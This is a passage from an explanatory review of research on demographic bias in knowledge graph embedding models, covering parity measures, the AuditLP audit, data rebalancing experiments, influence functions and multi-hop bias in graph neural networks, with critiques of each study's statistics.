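They also warn that a low NDKL does not prove fairness. Mattos and colleagues use the shares in the original graph as the target, so NDKL shows only whether a ranking departs from those shares. In Fisher and colleagues' copy of Wikidata, every military commander is male, so an all-male list of commanders would score zero, the best possible result.

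Nationality is harder to audit than gender because it has many more values. When Oldenburg and colleagues divided people into up to ten age groups (ten groups give 55 types of links), NDKL rose steadily while the parity score stayed close to zero. Part of the rise occurs because NDKL adds up deviations at every position, so an audit of 50 nationalities would probably score higher than an audit of two genders even if the model treated both attributes alike.

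Neither study used a knowledge graph. For the query (person, occupation, ?), the ranked results are occupations, which have no gender, so exposure doesn't apply directly. An auditor could instead compare how high the correct occupation ranks for men and for women.

### Professions predicted from embeddings

Keidar and colleagues wanted to find out which attributes deserve attention without relying on auditors' assumptions. They trained four embedding methods on FB15k-237: TransE, ComplEx, DistMult and RotatE, which treats a relation as a rotation. A separate classifier then used each person's embedding to predict their profession as one of the five most common or "other".

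For each profession, they compared how often the classifier predicted it for one group and for everyone else. They ignored the direction of each difference and added the differences up:

parity score = the sum over professions of |share of the group − share of everyone else|

For an attribute with several values, such as nationality, the overall score is the average of the scores for each value. Scores range from 0 to 2. A score of 0.28 means the classifier would have to change its prediction for 14% of the group to match the predictions for everyone else.

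The table gives the results for parity, for a measure that Keidar and colleagues call "predictive parity", and for Fisher and colleagues' embedding-shift measure:

| Measure | Attribute | TransE | ComplEx | DistMult | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Gender | 0.127 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.182 |
| Parity | Languages | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.227 | 0.211 |
| Parity | Nationality | 0.280 | 0.361 | 0.289 | 0.277 |
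| "Predictive parity" | Gender | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.01 |
| "Predictive parity" | Nationality | 0.267 | 0.296 | 0.215 | 0.368 |
| Embedding shift | Gender | 1.566 | 0.047 | 0.208 | 0.010 |
| Embedding shift | Languages | 0.824 | 0.293 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
| Embedding shift | Nationality | 0.724 | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.007 |

Nationality has the highest parity score under all four methods and gender the lowest. Gender ranks first by embedding shift under TransE and DistMult, while languages rank first under ComplEx and RotatE. Keidar and colleagues suggest that nationality may need correcting. They also suggest that the consistent pattern in the first two measures may come from the data or the classifier.

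The two rankings are compatible because the parity score can reflect anything in a person's embedding, while a high shift score for gender may partly result from the model placing "male" and "female" far apart. The shift measure can also produce strange results for individual professions. Under ComplEx and DistMult, "Prime Minister of Canada" was among the five professions that leaned most towards women.

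The high parity score for nationality could also be partly due to chance. Keidar and colleagues included every nationality with at least ten people in the test data, and gave small nationalities the same weight as large ones. Differences in either direction count as positive, so random variation always raises the score. If a classifier ignored nationality and spread its predictions evenly over the six options, a nationality with 40 people would still have an average score of about 0.28, and one with ten people would have almost 0.6. Men and women are both large groups, so chance has much less effect on the gender score. Without the sizes of the nationalities, it isn't clear how much of the difference between the TransE scores for nationality (0.28) and gender (0.13) is real.

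The "predictive parity" measure has a different problem. Keidar and colleagues describe it as a comparison of precision, but their printed formula is:

|P(predicted a, given that the true profession is a, in the group) − P(the same, for everyone else)|

This includes only people who really have profession a, so it compares recall. Precision would be calculated over the people for whom the classifier predicted a. If the code follows the formula, the table reports equal opportunity gaps, and the study has no results on predictive parity. The scores are again sums over professions, so 0.267 for nationality doesn't mean that recall differed by 27 points for any one profession.

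The classifier was also weak. It was right for 50–52% of people, and its average recall across the six options was 33–36%, compared with 17% for guessing. Keidar and colleagues trained the embeddings on the entire dataset, including the professions that the classifier had to predict. The test therefore measures how easily a classifier can read professions from the embeddings, and an audit of facts missing from the dataset might give different results.

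For Wikidata5m, they used embeddings that others had already trained, and a classifier with 11 options that was right 63–70% of the time. These are the lowest and highest scores across the four embedding methods:

| Attribute | Parity | Recall ("predictive parity") |
|---|---|---|
| Position played on a team | 1.11–1.26 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Sport | 0.64–0.78 | 0.0 |
| Given name | 0.51–0.63 | 0.09–0.11 |
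| Country of citizenship | 0.52–0.55 | 0.07–0.09 |
| Languages spoken | 0.46–0.57 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Place of birth | 0.47–0.52 | 0.02–0.08 |

The highest parity scores are the least worrying because they reflect information a good classifier should use. Someone recorded as a goalkeeper, for example, is almost certainly an athlete. Keidar and colleagues would correct only for given names, which normally shouldn't affect a person's occupation. Names often indicate gender and nationality, so the score for given names may reflect both.

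Das and colleagues object that the parity score depends on the underlying data, the classifier and the number of occupations. The number of occupations matters because combining them can hide differences between groups. For example, if "actor" and "singer" are one category, a group with more actors and fewer singers may have the same total as everyone else, and splitting the category reveals both differences. Splitting categories can therefore only raise the score or leave it unchanged. Part of the difference between the nationality scores of about 0.3 on FB15k-237 and the citizenship scores of about 0.5 on Wikidata5m may come from having 11 categories instead of six.

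The parity score is still useful despite this objection, because it measures the predictions users see, and the underlying data partly shapes those predictions. But the score can't isolate what the embedding method added.

### Recovering hidden occupations in 21 countries and regions

Das and Soni dealt with the problem of already-seen answers by deleting occupations before training. Their method, AuditLP, treats 20 countries and the Arabian Peninsula as separate graphs. In each one, it works as follows:

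1. Keep the occupations held by at least two men and two women.
2. For each occupation, choose half of the people who have it, in the same ratio of men to women, and delete that fact from the graph.
3. Train an embedding method on what remains. Das and Soni used TransE, DistMult, CompGCN and GeKC, a newer method that turns embedding models into models of probability.
4. Collect the deleted facts as true cases and add an equal number of people without the occupation as false cases.
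5. Join the vectors for the person, the relation and the occupation, and train a small neural network on 80% of the cases to decide whether the person has the occupation.
6. On the other 20%, compare the results for men and women.

The comparison uses the true positive rate, which is another name for recall, and the false positive rate, the share of people without the occupation whom the classifier wrongly gives it. Averaged over all occupations and places, the rates were:

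| Embedding method | Recall, men | Recall, women | False positives, men | False positives, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DistMult | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| CompGCN | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GeKC | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

GeKC has the largest recall gap, at 9 points, although it is also the most accurate method. CompGCN has no gap on average, though gaps in opposite directions for different occupations could cancel out.

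The classifier would be much less reliable in normal use than these rates suggest, because half of the test cases are true. In a graph of 10,000 men with 100 engineers, the TransE rates would mean finding 90 of the engineers and wrongly labelling 1,485 other men as engineers. Fewer than 6% of the men labelled as engineers would be engineers. Even a one-point difference in the false positive rate could then affect more people than the recall gap does.

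Das and Soni label an occupation "male-biased" if recall is sufficiently higher for men, or if recall is equal and men have sufficiently more false positives. They label it "female-biased" if the reverse is true, and "neutral" if both differences are below one percentage point. In France, Germany and Spain, the male-biased occupations included engineer, doctor and economist, and the female-biased ones included blogger and alpine skier. Film actor and artist were neutral in several countries, including Argentina and Canada.

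AuditLP usually labels an occupation "male-biased" when the model recovers it more often for men than for women whose occupation was hidden. Engineer could therefore be labelled female-biased if the model were better at finding female engineers, even though the stereotype is that engineers are men. False positives are closer to a measure of stereotyping, because they show whether the model wrongly predicts that a man is an engineer. But AuditLP compares them only if recall is equal, so it can label an occupation male-biased even if the model wrongly assigns it to women more often.

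Equal recall and equal false positive rates together are called equalised odds. This standard also conflicts with predictive parity when base rates differ. If the model in the opening example had 80% recall and 80% precision for both groups, it would wrongly label as engineers 10 of the 50 men who are not engineers (20%), but only 4 of the 80 women who are not (5%).

Many labels may also be due to chance. If an occupation has only two women in a country, AuditLP hides the occupation of one of them, and she has a one-in-five chance of being in the test data. If it has 50 women, about 25 have their occupation hidden and about five of those are in the test data. With five women, measured recall can only be a multiple of 20%. If the model's true recall were 86% for both genders, it would find all five women in about 47% of tests, and women would seem to have the advantage. In the other 53%, the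 women's recall would be 80% or lower, and men would usually seem to have the advantage.

Many of these accidental differences exceed the cut-offs. Das and Soni set the cut-offs for gender at one standard deviation below the average gender difference, which most occupations would exceed, but set those for age at one standard deviation above the average age difference, which only a minority would exceed. The gender and age labels are therefore not comparable.

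### Global North and South, or large and small datasets

For each place, Das and Soni counted the occupations that met each of the five conditions: higher recall for men, higher recall for women, more false positives for men, more false positives for women, and neutral. They then used a clustering program to group places with similar counts. They report that under all four embedding methods, the groups broadly match the division between the richer Global North and the poorer Global South, and they conclude that this pattern is universal.

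The groups differ in wealth. Under TransE, average GDP per person is about $44,800 and $30,600 in the two clusters assigned to the North, and $11,800 in the South. The South also scores worse on an index of gender equality (0.67, compared with 0.75 and 0.74).

However, the match is loose. CompGCN puts Israel, New Zealand and South Korea in the Southern cluster and Brazil in the Northern one. GeKC groups Spain and New Zealand with Nigeria and Egypt, and Argentina with Germany and the United States.

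The amount of data in each graph is another possible explanation, because the counts are totals and grow with the number of occupations. A country with 400 male-biased, 400 female-biased and 200 neutral occupations has the same proportions as one with 40, 40 and 20, but a program that compares the totals directly would treat them as very different. Das and Soni don't mention converting the totals to shares.

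Das (2025), in *Collaborative Challenges in Wikipedia and Wikidata*, a doctoral thesis that includes the AuditLP study, lists the number of occupations for 12 of the 21 places. The figures come from the earlier study by Das and colleagues, which required only one man and one woman per occupation, so the numbers in AuditLP must be somewhat lower. CompGCN's clusters divide these 12 places exactly by size:

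| CompGCN cluster | Occupations in the earlier data |
|---|---|
| North | United States 1,886, France 1,272, Germany 1,183, United Kingdom 1,153, Australia 746, Japan 683, Russia 676, Brazil 527 |
| South | India 430, Argentina 420, South Africa 290, Arabian Peninsula 200 |

Size would also explain why Brazil is in the Northern cluster. DistMult's three clusters follow size almost as closely. The first contains the places with 676 or more occupations, the second contains Brazil and Argentina, and the third contains the rest. Only India is out of order, with ten more occupations than Argentina. TransE puts Argentina in a Northern cluster but Brazil, which has more occupations, in the Southern one. GeKC fits less well because it separates Japan from Russia, although they have almost the same number of occupations, and puts Argentina with much larger countries.

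When Das and Soni repeated the analysis with young and old people, CompGCN produced the same two clusters as it had for gender. This could mean that gender and age biases follow the same economic division, but the clusters would also match if they mainly reflected the size of each graph.

TransE's main Northern cluster of 11 countries has an average similarity of only 0.35, compared with 0.87 for the Southern cluster, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. This measure ignores the size of the totals, so the Northern countries don't seem to share a distinctive pattern of bias.

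Wealth and data size are hard to separate because Wikidata overrepresents citizens of European and North American countries, as *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata* (Shaik et al., 2021) also found. Wealth could even affect the results through data size. In a small graph, each occupation has fewer people in the test data, so chance produces larger gaps and fewer neutral labels.

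Das and Soni also compare occupations whose labels differ between North and South. They suggest that those labelled male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South tend to be intellectual, while those with the reverse pattern tend to be physical. They relate this to the jobs men and women do or prefer in each region. But the labels describe how well a model recovers hidden facts, so they are not evidence of who does a job or wants it.

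The paper's lists don't fit the suggestion well either. Under TransE, the list of supposedly physical occupations includes lawyer, scientist, sociologist and university teacher. Businessperson, photographer and physician are on both lists, which is possible because countries in the same cluster can have different labels for an occupation. Under CompGCN, the list of supposedly intellectual occupations includes boxer, swimmer and tennis player.

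A fairer test would draw the same number of men and women for each occupation in every country, use only occupations that all the countries share, and cluster the countries by the share of occupations with each label. Repeating it with different random samples would show which labels are stable. If the division between North and South remained, the amount of data could no longer explain it.

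## Whether the data or the model is responsible

A researcher can find out what the data contribute to an association by changing the data and retraining the same model, and what the model contributes by changing the model and keeping the data the same. Researchers have done both with knowledge graphs, and both changes affect the results, so the data and the model may both be responsible.

### Repetition, amplification and reordering

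A model can repeat the associations in its training data at about the same strength, amplify them, or reorder them, so that different occupations become the most gendered. The figures in this invented example are the share of men with an occupation minus the share of women, in percentage points:

| | Engineer | Lawyer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | +5 | +2 | −4 |
| Predictions that repeat the data | +5 | +2 | −4 |
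| Predictions that amplify the data | +9 | +4 | −7 |
| Predictions that reorder the data | +1 | +6 | −4 |

To test whether a model repeats, amplifies or reorders the bias in its data, auditors must apply the same measure to the recorded and the predicted occupations. Matching figures support repetition, and the support is stronger if retraining the model on altered data changes its predictions to match. Amplification requires the predicted gap to be in the same direction as the recorded gap and larger by more than chance would produce. Reordering requires the model's ranking to differ from the data's ranking by more than it differs between two training runs of the same model. Runs vary because embeddings start from random values.

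A model can amplify an association without learning anything false. Suppose 55% of the women in a graph are actors and 45% are singers, and the shares are reversed for men. A model that is given only a person's gender and predicts the most likely occupation will choose "actor" for every woman and "singer" for every man. The gap between women and men in the share who are actors grows from 10 points in the data to 100 points in the predictions.

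Sasaki's standard graph neural network apparently amplified the small gap between Western and other people in the YAGO extract, but it nearly erased the large gender gap in the Wikidata extract. This kind of network therefore doesn't always amplify gaps in the data.

### Adding women to the training data

Radstok and colleagues argue that the bias comes from the data, not the models. To test this, they trained TransE and DistMult on Wikidata12k, added women to the dataset, and trained both models again. For each of the five most common occupations, they took the 100 people the model ranked as most likely to have it and compared the share of women among them with the share in the data.

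They chose the new women in three steps. They took all the women in Wikidata with one of the five occupations, kept those who had the most properties in common with the extract, and then narrowed these to the women whose facts pointed to entities already in it. The last step avoided adding entities that only women were linked to.

| Occupation | Women in original data | TransE | DistMult | Women in extended data | TransE | DistMult |
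|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13.4% | 20% | 17% | 33.9% | 47% | 49% |
| Writer | 24.8% | 25.3% | 28% | 34.7% | 74.7% | 61% |
| Actor | 57.1% | 61.6% | 50% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 63% |
| Footballer | 0.9% | 2% | 1% | 49.5% | 91.9% | 50% |
| Physicist | 1.8% | 2% | 5% | 26.5% | 44% | 58% |

With the original data, both models come close to repeating the recorded share of women, differing from it by about 3 percentage points on average. Even the difference for politicians under TransE is weak evidence that the model does more than repeat the data, since the share of women in a random list of 100 politicians would often be off by 3 or 4 points. The figures in the paper's introduction contradict its table. They put women at 20% of the politicians in the data and 12.4% of those predicted, which would suggest amplification.

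Adding women raised their predicted share for every occupation, which is good evidence that the data matter. But the predictions also moved further from the data, by 25 points on average for TransE and 16 for DistMult. Radstok and colleagues think the most likely reason is greater random variation. This could explain why TransE's list of 100 footballers was 92% women, even though a random sample of 100 from a group that is 49.5% women would nearly always include between 35 and 65 women. People with similar embeddings enter the top 100 together, so one training could produce a lopsided list and the next a different one. Repeating the training several times would show how much the lists vary.

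The experiment on DBpedia15k, for which Radstok and colleagues also removed some men, had similar problems. These are the results after the change:

| Occupation | Women in changed data | TransE | DistMult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officeholder | 54.2% | 83.8% | 53% |
| Athlete | 57.1% | 45% | 22% |
| Royalty | 55.8% | 74.7% | 61% |
| Sports manager | 14.2% | 15% | 12% |
| Scientist | 53.6% | 67.7% | 49% |

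DistMult follows the data closely for four of the five occupations. However, only 22% of the athletes it lists are women, although most athletes in the data are women.

Radstok and colleagues reasoned that a model reflects its data if it over-represents one gender only when the data are unbalanced. If it still does so after the data are balanced, either the model is inherently biased or it has learned from an imbalance the analysis missed. The over-representation grew after balancing, so by this test the imbalance they measured can't be the only cause. The two models' results for footballers also differ by 42 points after training on the same data, which the data alone can't explain.

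They also conclude that the models are less biased than the data, because women's predicted share is mostly higher than their recorded share. This reasoning works for politicians, where women are a minority, but not for footballers, because a predicted list that is 92% women is much less balanced than data that are 49.5% women.

Equalising the numbers of women and men also created new associations. In the original Wikidata12k, 13.4% of the women and 12.6% of the men were politicians. In the extended version, the figures are 9.2% and 13.1%, so being a politician is now associated with men. The share of women who are footballers rose from 2% to 40%, while the share of men stayed at 30%, so football is now associated with women. TransE's list of footballers may therefore reflect amplification, in which the model greatly strengthened this new association. To see what a model does when the data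 contain no association, a researcher would have to equalise these percentages instead of the headcounts.

### Why synthetic women did not help

Before adding data on real women, Radstok and colleagues tried to generate artificial examples with SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), a standard method for enlarging a small group in a dataset. SMOTE picks a member of the group and one of its near neighbours in that group, then creates a new example between them.

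SMOTE works on lists of numbers rather than on triples, so the embeddings were trained first. People were then sorted into ten categories, one for each combination of five occupations and two genders. SMOTE added synthetic examples to bring every category up to the size of the largest, about 1,850 male footballers, but the predictions remained unbalanced.

Their explanation is that the synthetic examples stay inside the existing cluster. If two female physicists have embeddings at (0, 1) and (0, 3), a synthetic one might be at (0, 2). If the model's best position for a physicist is (4, 2), the synthetic physicist is 4 units away from it, hardly closer than the original two, who are 4.1 units away. Enlarging the group this way only makes the female region more crowded. The extract also had few examples to work from, with two female physicists according to the paper's table and none according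 to its text.

SMOTE also created its examples after training, when the vectors for "physicist" and "occupation" were already fixed. The synthetic women therefore could not move those vectors closer to their own, the way real women's triples do during training.

### Links as well as headcounts

The number of links each person has may be one of the imbalances that a headcount misses. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sardina, Kelleher and O'Sullivan, 2024) reviews studies showing that embedding models learn well-connected entities better than poorly connected ones. One of those studies found that standard test sets contain too many well-connected entities, which makes the models seem more accurate than they are. *Knowledge graph embeddings or bias graph embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo, 2021) defines three kinds of skew in how researchers select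 facts for link prediction datasets, and reports that the nine models tested learned all three.

*Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Bonner, Kirik and colleagues, 2021) used Hetionet, a graph of diseases, genes and drugs with 2.2 million links. The model TransE gave genes with more links higher scores for association with a disease, for all 137 diseases in the graph. Some well-connected genes even outscored genes whose association with the disease was in the training data. Four other models showed the same pattern for breast cancer.

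They then took a gene with a single link, which TransE had ranked as the least likely to be associated with breast cancer, and gave it random links with no biological meaning. After retraining, it ranked among the most likely. They repeated this with ten different sets of random links. Because they changed only the links, the result shows that links can raise a gene's score even when they carry no relevant information.

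If the same is true of people, a well-documented man could outrank a woman with few facts as a likely engineer, even in a graph with equal numbers of men and women. But this doesn't explain the results for the extended version of Wikidata12k, where TransE put far more women than men at the top of its list of footballers even though the women still had fewer facts each (4.74 against 5.41). In the simplified version of TransE, having few facts can raise a person's rank, because fewer other facts pull the person away from the occupation's point. Which effect is stronger may depend on the graph and the model.

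Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, studied the influence of links more systematically, but in social networks. They generated artificial networks that resembled three real ones: links between political blogs, friendships on Facebook, and co-authorship of scientific papers. The sensitive attribute was political affiliation for the blogs and gender for the other two. They made 1,024 networks of each type, varying the relative size of the two groups and the strength of homophily, the preference for connecting within one's own group.

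They trained three standard link prediction methods on these networks and tried to predict each method's fairness scores from network structure alone. The structure explained at least 91% of the variation in the scores, and homophily alone achieved 81% to 97% of that accuracy. This is largely what would happen if the models repeated the patterns in the networks they were trained on, because the parity score compares predicted links within groups with predicted links between groups. A model that accurately reproduced a divided network would have a poor parity score.

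Marey and colleagues then adjusted statistically for homophily and tested standard methods and methods designed to be fair, using 256 networks of each type. Other features still affected parity, including whether one group had more of the best-connected people and how mixed each person's neighbours were. The direction of the effect on the equal opportunity gap varied with the method and the network.

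None of these networks was a knowledge graph. They had undirected links of one kind and only two groups, and the task was to recommend connections between people. The study gives a reason to check more than headcounts, but it can't show how much graph structure affects predictions of occupation.

### Tracing an association to single triples

Du and colleagues examined the contribution of individual facts. They studied occupations with at least 400 people in their Freebase extract, using the difference in TransE's errors as a group measure:

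group score = average error for women − average error for men

A positive score means that the occupation is easier to predict for men.

| Occupation | Group score | Men | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 0.087 | 3,110 | 78 | 2% |
| Engineer | 0.063 | 3,761 | 113 | 3% |
| Singer | 0.015 | 17,260 | 13,155 | 43% |
| Animator | −0.017 | 1,342 | 235 | 15% |
| Model | −0.031 | 1,595 | 5,876 | 79% |
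| Nurse | −0.098 | 36 | 466 | 93% |

Only singers and animators are out of order here, and Du and colleagues themselves say that the gender ratio has a great impact on the score but is not the only factor. Kraft and Usbeck therefore go too far when, in summarising this result, they say that the ratio doesn't predict the score.

The group score can reflect anything that differs between male and female engineers, such as when they lived or how many facts the graph has about them. The individual measure isolates the gender fact:

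individual score = error if recorded as female − error if recorded as male

If the gender fact explained the whole group score, the average individual score should correlate closely with the group score. Across occupations, the correlation was only 0.27. It rose to 0.50 when Du and colleagues averaged men and women separately, so that the gender with more people did not dominate. Much of the difference between occupations therefore seems to come from other facts about the people in them.

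#### How influence functions work

The direct way to measure a triple's contribution is to delete it and retrain the model. Training the model once took about 40 minutes, and the extract has roughly 15 million triples, so testing each one would take more than 1,000 years on the same machine. Du and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect of deleting a training example without retraining.

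Suppose a model learns only one number, the position of "engineer" on a line. Training minimizes the total squared distance from that position to 100 engineers, 95 men at 1 and five women at 0. The best position is the average, 0.95. Removing one woman from the data and fitting the model again moves the position to 95 ÷ 99 ≈ 0.9596, an increase of about 0.0096.

An influence function estimates this change from the original fit:

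estimated change = pull of the deleted example ÷ (number of examples × curvature)

The pull is the slope of her squared distance at the current position, which is 2 × (0.95 − 0) = 1.9. The curvature is how fast that slope changes as the position moves, which is 2 for a squared distance. The estimated change is 1.9 ÷ (100 × 2) = 0.0095, almost exactly the true change. For one of the men, the pull is 2 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.1 and the estimated change is −0.0005. Deleting one of the few women therefore moves the position 19 times as far as deleting one of the many men.

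TransE represents each entity with 200 numbers, so the curvature is a huge grid showing how each number affects the others. Du and colleagues derived a formula for this grid but kept only its diagonal, treating each number as independent. This made the estimates fast enough to calculate for every triple.

The researchers checked the estimates by deleting between 500 and 5,000 of the most influential triples for an occupation and retraining the model. The estimated and actual changes in the group score had a correlation above 0.95 for every occupation, but their sizes could still differ. For mathematicians, the plotted estimates add up to a fall of about 0.17, while the score fell by only about 0.05. The estimates are therefore better for ranking triples than for predicting the size of a change.

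#### Removing and adding triples

Deleting the most influential triples brought the score for mathematicians down to about zero and roughly halved the score for artists. Deleting the same number of random triples hardly changed either score. The association therefore depends on identifiable facts in the data, as it would have to if the model were repeating what the data contains.

Du and colleagues also tried adding invented people and then retraining the model. For an occupation with more men than women, they added enough invented women to make up half the difference, each with only a gender and an occupation. They added men in the same way where women were the majority.

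| Occupation | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 0.073 | 0.043 | 41% |
| Physicist | 0.022 | 0.002 | 90% |
| Actor | −0.077 | −0.065 | 15% |
| Nurse | −0.098 | −0.092 | 7% |

By this rule, nurses gained 215 dummy men, which raised the share of men from 7% to about 35%, yet the score barely changed. If headcounts were the main cause, it should have fallen much further. The dummy people have no employers, birthplaces or relatives, so they can't change the other differences between male and female nurses.

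#### The comparison with census data

To validate their measures, Du and colleagues used US census data from 2018 on the proportions of men and women in each occupation, and matched the census categories to Freebase's occupations by hand. Fisher and colleagues' embedding-shift measure is included for comparison:

| Measure | Correlation, everyone averaged together | Correlation, men and women averaged separately |
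|---|---|---|
| Embedding shift | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Individual score | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Group score | not applicable | 0.67 |

The significance levels that Du and colleagues report imply that they matched fewer than 40 occupations, so the differences between the measures could easily be due to chance. Their comparison with the census also can't separate the data's effect from the model's. Freebase's headcounts presumably resemble the US workforce to some degree, so a model that copied them perfectly would also match the census to some degree. To detect amplification, the researchers would have needed to compare the model with Freebase on a common scale, but their scores are differences in error and the data are counts of people.

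### Rankings in 13 countries and regions

Das and colleagues tested for reordering directly. For each of 13 countries and regions, they ranked occupations by the share of men who have the occupation minus the share of women, and then ranked them again by the embedding-shift measure for TransE and ComplEx. They took the 20 occupations at the top of the data's ranking and calculated:

rank deviation = average of (1 ÷ rank in the data − 1 ÷ rank in the model)

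| Place | TransE, male | TransE, female | ComplEx, male | ComplEx, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Germany | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| India | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Kenya | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

These numbers look small because the highest possible value is only 0.18, the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/20. A random ranking of the 1,886 American occupations would also score about 0.18. For American men, TransE's ranking therefore agrees with the data's top 20 no better than chance. Kenya has only 100 occupations, so a random ranking would score about 0.13.

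The formula can also miss a complete change of order. If a model reversed the order of the data's top 20 occupations, the positive and negative differences would cancel and the deviation would be zero. The formula detects only whether those occupations leave the top 20, and it gives most weight to the highest places.

Das and colleagues conclude that the embedding models alter the bias in the data. Their comparison can't establish this, because it uses one measure for the data and another for the embeddings. As in Bourli's comparison, the data measure ranks common occupations higher, so the two rankings could disagree even if the model had learned the data perfectly. Footballers, soldiers and politicians, all common occupations, topped the data's male rankings in almost every country.

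Applying one measure to several models of the same data gives better evidence for reordering. TransE and ComplEx produced lists with almost no overlap for the larger countries. In an appendix, Das and colleagues add DistMult, whose 80 most male occupations for the United States had an overlap of 0.00 with TransE's list and 0.01 with ComplEx's. Three such different rankings can't all match the ranking in the data. DistMult was a weaker model, placing the true triple in the top five 49% of the time, compared with 79% for TransE and 94% for ComplEx, but TransE and ComplEx also disagreed with each other, and both were fairly accurate. Training each model several times would show how much of the disagreement is random.

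The choice of model also affects errors in prediction. In the AuditLP study, Das, Soni and colleagues used the same Wikidata extracts with two models and found a recall gap between men and women with GeKC but none on average with CompGCN. GeKC's embeddings had 200 dimensions and CompGCN's had 100, so this setting may have contributed to the difference, as well as the type of model. The number of layers in a graph neural network is another such setting. Some newer models also use text, and Schwertmann and colleagues designed their audit to measure the difference this makes.

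### What each study supports

There is better evidence that models repeat and reorder the biases in their data than that they amplify them. Repeating and reordering are compatible, because predictions can follow a large change in the data while the exact order of occupations still depends on the model.

| Study | Repetition | Amplification | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radstok and colleagues | Supported with the original data; partly supported after adding women | Possible for footballers under TransE after adding women | Some support, because the order of the five occupations changed after adding women |
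| Du and colleagues | Supported, because changing the triples changed the scores | Not tested | Weak support from singers and animators |
| Das and colleagues | Not supported by the rankings | Not tested | Supported by the differences between models, but not by the comparison with the data |
| Marey and colleagues | Supported in social networks, for structure as well as group size | Not tested | Not tested |
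| Sasaki | Not supported in the two cases above | Apparent for nationality in YAGO, but not for gender in Wikidata | Not tested |

To separate the effects of the data and the model more precisely, researchers would need to train several models on several versions of the same graph, repeat each run from several random starts, and apply the same measure to the data and the predictions. A difference would have to exceed the variation between random starts before researchers could attribute it to either the data or the model.

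## Indirect associations, including nationality and salary

Triples in a knowledge graph join people to occupations and people to genders, so any association between "engineer" and "male" runs through those people. Multi-hop bias is an association of this kind, between two values joined only through other entities. Chuang, Lai and colleagues illustrate it with a small graph in *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs* (2022). A random walk from "engineer" to an engineer, and then to that person's gender, reaches "male" with probability 0.625 and "female" with probability 0.375.

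Five men and three women would give these figures. In a graph with Wikidata's share of men, an occupation that is 62.5% male would be more common among women than among men.

### How layers carry gender to an occupation

Chuang and colleagues study two graph neural networks, CompGCN and RGCN (relational graph convolutional network). Each RGCN layer has a separate matrix of learned weights for each relation and another for the entity's own vector.

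A simplified version with one number per entity shows what two layers do. "Male" starts at 1, "female" at −1 and everything else at 0, and each layer replaces an entity's number with the plain average of its neighbours' numbers. The graph has the eight engineers from the example and a ninth with no recorded gender.

1. In the first layer, each man averages "male" and "engineer" and gets 0.5. Each woman gets −0.5. The ninth person's only neighbour is "engineer", so that person stays at 0.
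2. In the second layer, "engineer" averages its nine people: (5 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 + 0) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.11. The occupation now leans slightly male.
3. In a third layer, the ninth person takes over the occupation's 0.11 and leans male too.

A real network's learned weights can strengthen, cancel or reverse this effect. Training alone can also move an occupation's vector towards a gender, so the association doesn't require two layers. This happens in TransE, which has no layers.

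Chuang and colleagues argue that earlier corrections fail because they remove gender only from people's vectors and leave the link between occupation and gender in place. This is plausible for a correction made after training, when the occupation's vector already encodes the association, but less convincing for one made during training. If the vectors of the people in the example contained no gender information after the first layer, the second layer would have none to pass on.

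### Two tests and their averaged gaps

The first of the study's two tests goes from an occupation to a gender and checks whether the occupation's own vector leans towards one gender. The second goes from a person to an occupation and checks whether gender affects the prediction through the person's vector. To test nationality and pay, the study uses salary bands instead of occupations.

Both tests use averaged versions of the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap:

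average parity gap = average over all values c of |P(predicted c, group A) − P(predicted c, group B)|

average opportunity gap = the same, counting only cases where c is the true value

With more than two groups, the calculation also averages over every pair of groups. Keidar and colleagues added up the differences across professions, whereas these metrics divide by the number of values, so the scores are not comparable. If a model assigns each player to one of six salary bands, the average parity gap can't exceed 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Even a gap of 0.25 means the model would have to change its predictions for three quarters of one group to match the other.

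Each difference is an absolute value, so a large salary gap doesn't show whether the model puts US players or foreign players in the higher bands.

The opportunity gap in the first test is also hard to interpret. Recall requires true cases, but an occupation has no true gender in the graph, and Chuang and colleagues don't explain which cases they counted as true.

### Whether more layers add more bias

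Chuang and colleagues conclude that bias grows as a network gets deeper. Their main evidence is a chart in which RGCN has much larger gaps with two or three layers than with one. Their detailed results for two and three layers don't show steady growth. These are the figures for gender and occupation in FB15k-237, before any correction:

| Model | Layers | First test, parity | First test, opportunity | Second test, parity | Second test, opportunity |
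|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGCN | 2 | 0.0744 | 0.0912 | 0.0801 | 0.2911 |
| RGCN | 3 | 0.0271 | 0.0531 | 0.1406 | 0.2492 |
| CompGCN | 2 | 0.0241 | 0.0376 | 0.0265 | 0.0253 |
| CompGCN | 3 | 0.0341 | 0.0343 | 0.0513 | 0.0633 |

For RGCN, three of the four gaps shrink when the network gains a third layer, and the first of them falls by almost two thirds. (The paper prints CompGCN's 0.0513 as 0.0013 in another place, probably by mistake.)

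The study also includes the basketball data and a graph made from Pokec, a Slovak social network, where the question is whether gender affects a person's field of work. With two models, three datasets and four gaps, there are 24 comparisons between two layers and three:

| Gap | Larger with three layers | Smaller with three layers |
|---|---|---|
| First test, parity | 2 | 4 |
| First test, opportunity | 2 | 4 |
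| Second test, parity | 6 | 0 |
| Second test, opportunity | 4 | 2 |

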